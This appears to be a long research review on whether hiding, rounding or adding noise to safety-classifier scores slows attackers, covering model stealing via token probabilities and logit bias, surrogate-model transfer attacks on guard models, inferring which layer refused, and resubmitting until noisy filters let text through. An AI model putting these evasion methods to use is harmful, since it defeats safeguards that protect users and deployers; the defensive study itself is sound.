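The numbers from GPT-6 Astra weren't ordinary confidence scores either. Li and colleagues reached it through a service that doesn't pass on the model's internal probabilities, so they asked it to write a probability in its answer. Such a number may not track small changes in the request well. GPT-6 Astra also chose a different action on 7.5% of repeated identical requests, compared with 1.0% for Jev. An attacker who sees only actions can mistake such a change for progress, or get a request through by luck.

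Li and colleagues repeated the search on phishing emails, where the judge chooses only between "phishing" and "legitimate". Depending on the version of the search, it got 6 or 7 of 50 emails past Jev, a decision model, and between 13 and 20 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. The difference of one email for Jev suggests that feedback had little effect, at least within eight queries. They also tested Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, two of Meta's purpose-built guard models, but not with this search, so the comparison includes no model trained only as a guard.

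Birur and colleagues made a second comparison, with larger numbers but less control. They attacked gpt-6-luna through an OpenAI interface that returns probabilities and through the ordinary chat interface, which doesn't. In the chat version, the attacker asked each question nine times and used how often each answer came back as a rough probability, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with noisy copies of a picture. The search succeeded on 88.2% of tests with the returned probabilities and 76.5% without them. Each success cost about seven times as much in the chat version, mostly because every evaluation took nine calls.

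This fits the idea that scores mainly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but the two interfaces differ in other ways. The interface that returns probabilities has its own hidden instructions and calibration, and it shows the model the answer names, which the added text could mention. Birur and colleagues say they can't attribute the gap to any one difference. Their only evidence that both interfaces use the same model is that both report the same model name.

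## If scores are hidden, can an attacker recover them?

An attacker can usually recover hidden scores at least in part, using anywhere from no extra queries to about a hundred times as many. One way to estimate a hidden probability is to ask the same question nine times and count the answers, as Birur and colleagues did. Other ways depend on what the service still returns, which settings the caller controls and whether the classifier is public. Some of the best measurements come from attempts to copy a model rather than evade one, so their ratios apply only loosely to safety classifiers.

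### Rounding and severity bands

Rounding hides small improvements, especially near 0 and 1, where the S-shaped curve flattens. With scores rounded to two decimals, a score near 0.5 moves to the next value when the underlying total changes by about 0.04. Near 0.99, the total has to change by about 1.1, nearly 30 times as much.

In the eight-word example, an attacker who sees scores rounded to one decimal still finds the same pair of words in the same ten queries. The original message scores 0.9. Replacing word 2 lowers the score to 0.7, replacing word 6 lowers it to 0.8, and replacing any other word leaves it at 0.9. If the message had two more words weighing 1.5 each, the total would rise to 9.0, and every version with one word replaced would round to 1.0. The attacker would then have to replace several words before seeing any change. Rounding therefore hinders attackers most on texts far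 above the threshold and least on borderline texts.

The line between two blocked bands works like a second decision boundary, so an attacker can use hard-label methods there while the text is still far from being allowed. A deployer can prevent this by merging all the blocked bands in its replies. For example, a product built on Microsoft's filter could return only "blocked" for both medium and high, and still keep the full scale in its own logs.

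The main measurements of rounding come from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who tried to copy models through the interfaces that companies offer for querying them. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which gives an input x the confidence

1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w is a list of d weights, one per feature, and β is a constant. Each exact confidence gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are normally enough, as for Lowd and Meek's linear classifiers. On Amazon's machine-learning service, the researchers copied models that they had trained in their own accounts. Each copy took between 278 and 1,485 queries, cost at most $0.15 and agreed with the original on every input tested.

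Rounding the confidences to four or five decimals had no effect on attacks that copy softmax models, which extend logistic regression to several classes. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, because it uses the exact confidence to identify which branch an input has reached. Someone searching for a text that passes only needs to know roughly which edits help, so the softmax result is probably the better guide, although Tramèr and colleagues didn't test evasion.

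They also measured attacks on services that return no confidences. For two-class linear models, the method of Lowd and Meek took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Another method needs fewer queries. It trains a rough copy on a few labels, submits the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy on the labels returned. With 827 queries on average, it produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. Copying softmax models took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with confidences. Copying small neural networks took about 108,000 queries for 99% agreement on test data.

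### Withdrawn token probabilities

For years, companies that host language models have offered token probabilities, which serve as confidence scores for guard models such as Llama Guard. They have also offered a setting called logit bias, which lets the caller raise or lower a token's logit, the raw number from which the model calculates that token's probability. Researchers found that using the two together reveals values the interface was not meant to return.

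Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to copy the last layer of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. This cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the layer's size, for $200 and $800, and estimated that copying the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

The researchers also compared how many queries it takes to recover logits with and without probabilities. When the service returns the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, one query recovers four logits. When it returns only the chosen token, the caller can still raise another token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias needed shows how far behind that token was. By adjusting many tokens at once, the researchers recovered logits at 3.7 queries each, about 15 times as many as with probabilities.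 They calculated that even the best possible method would need at least half as many queries as theirs.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated a larger ratio. Recovering equivalent information from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $410 to $512 with log probabilities and about $16,384 without them, by their estimate. The higher figure assumes an older method that handles one token at a time, which probably explains much of the difference between the two papers.

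| Goal | Source | With numbers | Without numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a two-class linear model | Tramèr and colleagues | About 40 queries | About 2,050 queries | 50 |
| Copy a softmax model | Tramèr and colleagues | About 260 queries | About 26,000 queries | 100 |
| Recover one logit of a language model | Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 queries | 3.7 queries | 15 |
| Recover a language model's output space | Finlayson and colleagues | $410 | $16,384 | 40 |

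Finlayson and colleagues point out that once someone has mapped the model's output space, each further full output takes far fewer queries, about 800 instead of 20,000 in their example with log probabilities. That person can publish the map, so others may not need to make their own.

In 2023, OpenAI stopped callers from combining log probabilities with the echo option, a combination that had shown them probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt. In 2024, after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returns. Google also changed its interface. These changes make the attack more expensive but don't rule it out. Removing logit bias would work better, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers use it to block unwanted words and control the format of answers. Carlini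 and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still allow some of these uses.

Returning fewer probabilities does little to hide a guard model's score, because the score depends only on the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". A short list can also reveal information from a general model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits were enough to predict, with better than chance accuracy, details of the input that the query hadn't asked about.

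The bias setting matters more. Suppose a service hid a guard model's probabilities but let callers add a bias to the word "safe". The bias at which the verdict changed would reveal the score. Searching a range of 20 to a precision of 0.02 takes about ten verdicts per text, so hiding the probability would increase the number of queries an attacker needs tenfold at most. A threshold that the caller can set would reveal the score in the same way. The deployer can prevent both by fixing these settings on its own servers. End users can't normally change them, so this is mainly a problem for services that sell a classifier to developers, some of whom may be attackers.

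### Asking the model how confident it is

A general-purpose language model used as a classifier may state its confidence as a number or a word when asked. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) tested whether an attacker can use this stated confidence instead of a score. The targets were Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which classified film reviews by sentiment (SST-2) and news items by topic (AG News), and answered yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning (StrategyQA).

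For each text, the researchers asked the model for several guesses (20 on the first two tasks), then for its confidence in each on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". They calculated a score for each class by adding up points for the guesses and their confidence levels and dividing by the total. The attacker replaced up to five words with synonyms, keeping each replacement that lowered the score for the current answer.

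On SST-2 with Llama 3, the attack that used stated confidence succeeded on 19.7% of texts, compared with 9.7% for SSPAttack, the better of two hard-label attacks. Successful attacks took about 26 queries with stated confidence and 83 with SSPAttack. The stated-confidence attack had the highest success rate on all three tasks with both models, although its lead on SST-2 with Mistral was less than two percentage points.

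These numbers leave out failed attempts, so they overstate the reduction in queries. On SST-2 with Llama 3, the attack with stated confidence averaged 21.8 queries per text over all attempts. SSPAttack averaged 11.1, probably because it stops early when its first random changes don't alter the label. Dividing by the success rates gives about 110 queries per success with stated confidence and 114 with SSPAttack. Stated confidence mainly let the attacker succeed on more texts, though it also used 3% to 36% fewer queries per success than SSPAttack in five of the six comparisons and more in the sixth.

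Stated confidence can help an attacker even when it is inaccurate. Llama 3's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well on SST-2 but poorly on StrategyQA (0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the attack succeeded most often on StrategyQA, at 45.7%. The model got only 60% of those questions right before the attack, so many of its correct answers were probably easy to change.

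None of these tasks involved safety. When Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as a judge of harmful requests, its written probabilities didn't raise the attacker's success rate. A deployer can also avoid the problem by using a separate guard model and passing nothing from it to the user except a fixed label. This doesn't work if the chatbot judges requests itself, since the user can ask it how close the decision was.

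### Public guards and private copies

Hiding the score protects very little if the deployer uses an unchanged public guard model, because anyone who guesses which model it is can compute its scores privately. If only the threshold is secret, an attacker can find it to within 0.01 from about seven verdicts on texts with known scores. Secret changes to the model's harm categories or weights protect more, because the attacker can then only estimate the scores.

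When the guard is private, the attacker needs a surrogate model, such as a different public guard or a copy trained on the target's verdicts. A rough copy may be enough. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Nicolas Papernot and others, who built copies of neural networks that agreed with the target only about 80% of the time. Inputs that fooled the copy still fooled the target with high probability. The attacker has to query the real service to train a copy, and some of those queries get blocked, but the search that follows runs on the copy, where the service can't see or block it.

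The evidence on transfer between safety classifiers is thinner. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, built a test system with separate classifiers for a chatbot's incoming requests and its answers. Both classifiers used Gemma 2, a general language model, given instructions and a few examples. The strongest ordinary attack they tried got no detailed harmful answers from this system on a set of unambiguously harmful requests. They then prepared an attack entirely on a stand-in built from a different public model, Qwen3. Against the original system, this attack succeeded on 33% of the requests, with 40 attempts at each.

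This result needs several qualifications. The researchers chose which version of the attack to use by checking it against the target's individual components, which a real outsider may not be able to do. Both the stand-in and the target were general language models prompted to act as classifiers, so they may share more weaknesses than a public guard shares with one trained on private data. One part of the attack would have failed against a system that checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. On the other hand, the target was stricter than most products could tolerate, because the researchers set its thresholds so low that it refused 15% of harmless requests.

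McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make their guards unlike anything an attacker can download, for example by training on private data or starting from an unreleased base model. They also advise against releasing models closely related to a deployed guard, or offering them through a moderation interface. These measures would make surrogates less useful to attackers, but they conflict with companies' reasons for publishing guards. Llama Guard is useful to other developers because it is public, and OpenAI's free endpoint lets small companies filter content they might not otherwise check.

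### Which layer refused, and when

A system with several layers can reveal more than a single classifier. If the first filter refuses a request, the attacker knows that the request never reached the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses the next version, the attacker has made progress, because that version passed the first filter. In the test by McKenzie and colleagues, an attacker who saw only refusals, but knew which component had produced each one, succeeded on 71% of the harmful requests.

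That is more than twice the 33% for the attack prepared on a stand-in, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing which layer refused. The researchers developed the first attack directly against the target system and used 507 hours on a high-end graphics chip, compared with 15 hours for the second. A fairer test would run the same attack on the same system with and without this information.

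Real systems have leaked it too. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 stated which component had blocked a request. For GPT-5, users could infer it by comparing replies over several queries. They suggest two changes:

- Make all refusals look alike. When a classifier blocks a request, the chatbot itself can write the refusal, so that its wording doesn't differ from the chatbot's own refusals.
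- Run every layer even after an earlier one has blocked the request. Otherwise a fast refusal points to the first filter and a slow one to a later layer.

Running every layer uses computing power on requests that the system has already decided to refuse. Identical refusals leave honest users unable to tell whether to rephrase a clumsy question or give up, and make it harder for developers to find out why their product blocked a customer.

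Category labels can reveal an attacker's progress, as bands do, because a rewording may clear one flag while the message stays blocked. Each flag that OpenAI's endpoint returns has its own boundary that an attacker can search for. A deployer that receives these flags can choose to show users only the overall verdict. If users need a reason, one broad explanation, such as a link to the content rules, reveals less than a list of categories.

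### A parallel from privacy research

Researchers studying training-data privacy have tested more directly whether hiding confidences works. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's data, was in a model's training set. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the usual attack submits the record and checks whether the confidence is high. Withholding the confidences is therefore an obvious defence to try.

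Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, got around it by measuring how much they could change a record before its label changed. For a logistic regression model, the distance from a record to the decision boundary is

σ⁻¹(h(x))/‖w‖,

where h(x) is the confidence, σ⁻¹ undoes the S-shaped curve and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, which is the same for every record. Ranking records by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. The researchers expected this to hold roughly for neural networks too. They estimated the distance with HopSkipJump, the hard-label image attack, or by adding random noise to the record and counting how often the label stayed the same.

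On images, the attack based on distance did at least as well as the one that used confidences. On other data, such as shopping and location records, the noise method came within four percentage points of the attack that used confidences, with 10,000 queries. It also defeated defences that disguise the confidences but leave the labels nearly unchanged, because it doesn't use the confidences. Only two defences helped much, both applied during training: differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights.

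This success took many queries per record, though, while the ordinary attack needs only one. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify members reliably without also flagging many non-members. The models that Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked were also small and heavily overfitted, which makes membership easier to detect by any method.

The number of queries would matter more to someone attacking a safety classifier, because blocked queries can count against the account. A service that labels shopping records has no reason to treat 10,000 slightly altered copies of one record as misconduct, unless it monitors for such patterns.

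## Does adding noise to scores or verdicts slow the attacker?

Noise slows an attacker who treats every reply as exact, sometimes by a large factor, but it does much less against one who expects it. If only the scores are noisy, the attacker can average repeated readings, or ignore the scores and search with verdicts. If verdicts are noisy too, hard-label searches also need more queries, but honest users get random errors, and a blocked text may pass when sent again. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

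### Where the error goes in

A deployer can add noise at several points, starting with the input. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, add a small random amount to every pixel, so the returned score is for a slightly different image from the one the attacker sent. This takes one line of code but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5%, and a standard deviation of 0.02 lowered it to 73.9%.

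Output noise is added to the scores after the classifier calculates them. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) found almost no loss of accuracy with noise up to a standard deviation of 0.02, presumably because noise that small rarely changes which label scores highest.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes multiplying the logits, the raw numbers behind the scores, by a random positive factor that changes with every query. The highest logit stays the highest, so the label never changes, but the confidence scores vary from query to query. In the eight-word example, the original message lies 2.8 above the threshold and the version without word 2 lies 0.8 above it, so their true scores are 0.943 and 0.690. If the service multiplies these distances by a random number between 0.5 and 10, the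 second message can get any score from 0.60 to 0.9997. A single comparison of the two messages then gives the wrong order about one time in nine. A comparison between the original and the version without word 3, which differ by only 0.1, gives the wrong order nearly half the time.

Shaped scores are false scores that the deployer calculates to keep the label but point the attacker's search in the wrong direction. They contain no randomness, so the same input always gets the same false score.

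### Averaging the noise away

Suppose a service adds noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 to each score, drawn afresh for every query. An attacker wants to know whether an edit has lowered the score by some amount d. They submit both versions n times and compare the two averages. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), so the true gap is two standard deviations wide when

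n = 8σ²/d².

For an improvement of 0.01, this takes 200 readings of each text, so one comparison takes 400 queries instead of the two needed without noise. For an improvement of 0.1, it takes two readings of each text. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of readings in both cases.

Noise therefore slows a search most when the search depends on small improvements. In the eight-word example, removing word 2 lowers the score by 0.25 and removing word 6 lowers it by 0.16, and the attacker can notice either drop from a single reading of each version. Confirming the 0.006 drop from removing word 3 would take about 600 readings, but the attacker has no reason to care about word 3. By the same formula, the slight natural noise in OpenAI's 2024 endpoint would have hidden only improvements smaller than about 0.001 from an attacker taking single readings.

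Aithal and Li are much more pessimistic about the attacker's prospects. They calculate that output noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies the number of queries by about 5,000 on a CIFAR-10 classifier and by 90 billion on an ImageNet one. They also call repeated queries impractical. Their reasoning agrees with the formula above, since the number of queries again grows roughly with the square of the noise. Their estimates are higher because the attack they analyse improves the score by less at each step. It moves the picture by tiny random steps towards a chosen wrong label, and in their CIFAR-10 model one such step changes the target label's score by 0.0002 on average. For a change that small, the formula gives 20,000 readings of each picture.

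An attacker can avoid some of the noise's effect by taking larger steps. Aithal and Li object that larger steps make the estimate of the direction worse, which must be true for large enough steps. But when *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) varied the step size of the hard-label attack HopSkipJump on classifiers without noise, the attack performed about equally well over several orders of magnitude. The score-based Square Attack also makes much larger changes than the steps in Aithal and Li's calculation, so each trial can move the score much further.

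Byun and colleagues raise another objection to averaging when the noise is added to the input. Because a neural network isn't linear, the average score of many noisy copies of a picture may differ from the score of the clean picture. They illustrate this with the sum of the squares of all the pixel values. For a black picture the sum is zero, but with noise it averages σ² times the number of pixel values, or about 15 for an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.01. This is correct, but the offset doesn't hurt the attacker much in their example, because it is the same for every picture and cancels out when the attacker compares two. In a neural network the offset would vary from picture to picture. However, the attacker needs to know the average behaviour of the noisy classifier, because that is the one deployed.

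Averaging fails if the noise is fixed for each input, for example because the service derives it from the text and a secret key, since every reading of a text then returns the same score. The attacker gets only one noisy comparison per edit. With noise of 0.05, that comparison is right 56% of the time for an improvement of 0.01 and 92% of the time for an improvement of 0.1. An attacker could instead average over near-identical versions of a text, which would each carry different noise, but the edits themselves would also shift the score.

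Noise slows the attacker only if it differs between inputs. If the service adds the same error to every score, the error cancels out when the attacker compares scores, and the search proceeds as it would without the defence.

### Scores shaped to mislead

Some defenses shape the scores to try to stop attackers from undoing the change by averaging. An early example, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), had two forms. One reversed the slope of the scores, so that a picture closer to the decision boundary appeared further away. An attacker who knew this could search in the opposite direction. The other made the score rise and fall as the picture approached the boundary, which trapped the search in the dips.

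Dashtbani and colleagues showed that an attacker can escape the waves because they are predictable. Their attacker follows the returned scores as usual until a set number of steps brings no improvement, then tries to make the score worse until it gets stuck at a peak, and then reverses again. This raised the success of attacks on the wavy version by more than 35%.

The newest variant is gradient confusion, from Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Many score-based attacks on images try to shrink f, the gap between the two highest probabilities. The attacker estimates its slope, ∇f, from small differences between replies. Gradient confusion returns false probabilities p̃ instead of the true ones p, with a false gap f̃, and chooses them to

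minimise ∇f · ∇f̃, subject to Σ|p_i − p̃_i| ≤ 0.5.

The product ∇f · ∇f̃ is positive when the two slopes point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. The limit of 0.5 keeps the false probabilities fairly close to the true ones, and a final correction restores the original top label if it has changed. The deployer needs access to the model's internals for this calculation, which adds about 15% to the running time.

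Javeri and colleagues compared gradient confusion with five other defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing each attack up to 1,000 queries per image. The table shows how often two score-based attacks still succeeded. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Input noise | 1% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
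| Output noise | 0.6% | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling | 0% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Wavy scores (AAA) | 0.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

When the Square Attack beat gradient confusion, it took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 with no defence. The average dropped because it leaves out failures and the attacks that still succeeded mostly did so almost at once, not because the defence made the attack faster. Gradient confusion wasn't always the best choice. Against a newer type of network on ImageNet, the Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures with gradient confusion and 26.7% with the wavy scores.

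The researchers ran these tests on their own defence. One of them, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh, also co-wrote the paper on random scaling, so two of the defences in the table come from overlapping teams.

Gradient confusion returns scores that are far from the true ones. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, against 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for the wavy scores and 0.26 for output noise. This exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the method rescales the probabilities after the optimisation so that they add up to one. For a classifier with two outcomes, a sum of 0.58 would mean a score that is off by 0.29, so a text with a true score of 0.95 could come back as 0.66.

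Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of the Square Attack on ImageNet. One averaged ten readings of each picture, and the other used the reversing method of Dashtbani and colleagues.

| Defence | Averaging | Reversing | More successful of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy scores (AAA) | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

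Gradient confusion performs best, but this is a weak test of it. Averaging was designed for random noise and can't help against a defence that always gives the same reply to the same query, and reversing was designed for waves. Neither attack was redesigned around how gradient confusion chooses its false scores, as an adaptive attack normally would be. Any ranking is also likely to be short-lived because new defences keep appearing, including *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which is aimed at adaptive score-based attacks.

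### The limit on defences that keep the verdict

A defence that alters or hides the scores but leaves the verdicts unchanged does not slow a hard-label attack, which uses only the verdicts. Random scaling, shaped scores and hiding the scores therefore can't make an attacker use more queries than a hard-label attack needs. Dashtbani and colleagues say that random scaling is not effective against hard-label attacks, but they consider it worthwhile because score-based attacks on images may take dozens of queries where hard-label ones take thousands.

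For untargeted attacks on images, the newer hard-label attacks have reduced that gap. RayS succeeded on 67.6% of ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries, with pixel changes of at most 0.03. Javeri and colleagues also allowed 1,000 queries, but with larger changes of 0.05. In their tests on ImageNet, the Square Attack succeeded on 59.8% of pictures against random scaling and 47.1% against wavy scores on one network, and on 33.8% against gradient confusion on another. The networks and pictures differ between the two papers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attacker facing these defences would probably have done better by ignoring the scores. If so, a success rate of 30% or 40% shows how badly the scores misled one attack, and the classifier was easier to fool than that rate suggests.

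Because of this limit, a label-preserving defence can slow the attacker a lot only when verdicts alone are a poor guide, as in targeted attacks on images with 1,000 classes. It can add very little protection when hard-label attacks work nearly as well as score-based ones, however it distorts the scores.

Whether a defence preserves the verdict also depends on who sets the threshold. Random scaling preserves it at the threshold around which it scales, but several of the services described at the start return a score and let the developer choose the threshold. Suppose a developer blocks only messages that score above 0.8. With the same random factors as before, the message with a true score of 0.690 would get a returned score above 0.8 in about 87% of calls, so the developer would usually block a message that their own policy allows. A defence that doesn't reduce accuracy on ImageNet, where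 only the top label counts, could therefore greatly reduce accuracy for such a developer.

### Noise that changes verdicts

A deployer can slow hard-label attacks as well only by letting some verdicts be wrong. Input noise can do this by moving an input across the decision boundary. In *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) try to limit these errors by adding noise only when the classifier's top confidence is low. Hard-label searches have to work near the boundary, where confidence is low, while most ordinary images get high confidence. On ImageNet, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to images with a top confidence below 0.3 reduced accuracy by about 1%. It cut the success rate of every hard-label attack they tested to zero, and of every score-based attack to 8% or less.

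They ran the published attacks with default settings, however, so none of the attackers allowed for noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested one such attack, HopSkipJump, on MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits, and flipped one verdict in 20 at random. The altered pictures ended up nearly four times as far from the originals as without noise. The binary search is especially sensitive to noise. If it takes ten verdicts and each is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong turn is 40%.

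Sending each query three times and taking the majority verdict lowers the error per verdict from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance that a search goes wrong to about 7%. With this change, HopSkipJump nearly recovered its original quality at 5% noise, but not at 10%. Repeating every query equally often is wasteful, though, because most of the uncertainty lies in a few places.

PopSkipJump, their redesigned attack, spreads its queries more carefully. In place of the ordinary binary search, the attacker keeps a probability for each possible position of the boundary, along with estimates of how noisy the replies are, and always submits the input whose verdict should reduce the uncertainty most. The estimated noise level then determines how many verdicts to collect for the next direction. If the boundary is sharp and a share ε of verdicts is flipped at random, this number grows in proportion to

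1/(1 − 2ε)².

That is 1.2 times as many verdicts for ε = 5%, 1.6 times for 10%, 4 times for 25% and 25 times for 40%. At 5% and 10%, PopSkipJump produced pictures as close to the originals as it did without noise, using about 35% more queries than ordinary HopSkipJump.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then attacked several published defences that rely on randomness, including input noise, random cropping and random removal of parts of the network. They conclude that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness", but by robustness they mean how close the altered pictures come to the originals, not how many queries the attack takes. With the strongest noise, an attack could take a million queries. So verdict noise can greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needs, but only at levels that few services could accept. By the formula, quadrupling the queries needed to find a direction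 would mean getting a quarter of all verdicts wrong.

If a service flips even 5% of verdicts at random, it blocks 50 of every 1,000 harmless messages. Most messages to most products are harmless, so these wrongly blocked messages could easily outnumber the harmful ones.

Random verdicts also let an attacker skip the search and resubmit the same text until it passes. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a classifier correctly blocks a text with probability p on each try, the chance that it blocks all of N tries is p^N. At p = 95%, a harmful text has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries, and it keeps its full meaning because nothing in it changes. A hard-label search would normally take far more queries, so in this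 case the noise speeds up the attack.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 defence that adds noise to many copies of a picture and returns the majority label. They compared fresh noise for each query with noise from a fixed random seed, which always gives the same verdict on a given picture. As the number of tries grew, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with the fixed seed, even when each verdict combined 100 copies. For a text filter, fixing the noise for each input would stop an attacker from gaining anything by resubmitting the same text, but the attacker could easily reword the text to get new noise.

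Limiting noise to the area near the decision boundary reduces the harm to honest users only if few ordinary texts fall there. The decision model in *One Word Opens the Gate* gave the texts it correctly blocked a median probability of only 0.57. Adding Aithal and Li's noise of 0.1 to both of the model's probabilities would let a harmful text at that median pass about one time in six.

### Noise in text classifiers

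Input noise for text has to delete or replace words at random, because a word can't be changed by a small random amount. These edits can change the score a lot, so defences that use them usually take a vote over many altered copies. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), classifying a test set of film reviews took 75 seconds with plain BERT and about 1,750 seconds with either of two such defences.

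The paper's own method, AdvFooler, leaves the text unchanged and adds random numbers to the internal values that pass from each layer of the network to the next. The deployer chooses the largest amount of noise that keeps the loss of accuracy on a test set to about 1%. The same run took 77 seconds with AdvFooler, which needs no retraining.

The noise is meant to disrupt the ranking of words by importance that attacks such as TextFooler start with. In one news item, "Airlines" was the most important word without noise and "Yesterday" was the most important with it. An attacker who starts with "Yesterday" wastes queries on synonyms that barely affect the score. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with improved training.

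| Classifier and texts | Success without noise | Success with noise | Average queries without noise | Average queries with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 60.9% | 45.9% | 317 | 701 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 56.2% | 42.8% | 336 | 717 |
| BERT, IMDB | 87.2% | 47.3% | 439 | 2,759 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 87.8% | 32.0% | 456 | 3,255 |

The noise roughly doubled the number of queries on news items and multiplied it by six or seven on film reviews. The averaging formula suggests that this is because film reviews are much longer, so a single word usually moves the score less and noise hides its effect more easily. Requests to a chatbot are often short, so the effect of noise on them would be closer to its effect on news items.

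TextFooler treated each score as exact in these tests. Hoang and colleagues say that they did not consider an attacker who repeats queries and averages the scores, and that the average would be close to each word's true importance. Ranking the words of a 215-word review with ten readings each would take about 2,150 queries, fewer than an attacker who doesn't average already needs when noise is added. Whether ten readings would be enough depends on the noise level, and the published figures don't settle it.

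Hoang and colleagues also ran the hard-label attack of Maheshwary and colleagues. Its success rate against BERT fell from 38.1% to between 5.7% and 15.4%, depending on the amount of noise. Noise can make the classifier misjudge a text by chance, which can lead the attacker to restore one original word too many. Hoang and colleagues counted an altered text as a success only if the classifier got it wrong in most of five further tries. That is a sensible test of whether the text fools the classifier, but someone trying to get a message past a filter needs it to pass only once, so these rates probably understate what such a person could do.

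These texts were all news items and film reviews. Some safety judges are unintentionally noisy. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was less consistent than Jev on repeated requests, and the search succeeded more often against it. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that noise helped the attacker, but the result gives no sign that inconsistency protected GPT-6 Astra.

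Shaped scores are also harder to use with safety classifiers, because they depend on having many classes. With 1,000 probabilities, a deployer can change the ones that matter least to honest users and still change the direction of the apparent slope. With only "harmful" and "harmless", there is a single number to change, and in the formula that Javeri and colleagues use, the false slope equals the true slope times a factor that is never negative. The defence can therefore flatten the slope by pushing the score towards 0 or 1, much as rounding does near the ends of the scale, but it can't change the slope's direction. A deployer could still reverse the scores or make them wavy, as AAA does, but the reversing attack was designed for that kind of defence.

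## Is it worth hiding scores from users?

Hiding scores from users of a finished product is usually worth it, because they have little use for the scores and an attacker may need more queries without them. Hiding scores from developers is harder to justify, since they need them to run a classifier well. How much an operator gains by hiding scores depends on how much each extra query burdens the attacker, especially when the query is blocked.

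### What a blocked query costs

Most attack research counts all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues use a formula that charges extra for the flagged ones:

cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c_0 is the small cost of sending any query, such as a fee or a delay. Q_flagged is the number of queries the classifier blocks, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each blocked query. One way to estimate c_flagged is to divide the price of a new account by the number of flags that close one. If an account costs $5 and the operator closes it after 20 flags, each flag costs 25 cents.

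Debenedetti and colleagues used rules that social networks had published by 2023 to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an unflagged one. Facebook stopped people from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them put 1,000 photos in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after repeated violations. They infer that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. They call this an educated guess, because platforms reveal little about their filters.

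They also ran five hard-label image attacks on ImageNet, treating each picture's original class as the one a filter would block. The share of queries that got the blocked label ranged from 50% for one version of HopSkipJump to 84% for the Boundary Attack. An attack with a higher share of flagged queries can still need fewer of them in total. The classifier flagged 74% of RayS's queries, but that was only 244 queries, while HopSkipJump needed 1,789 flagged queries to reach the same distortion.

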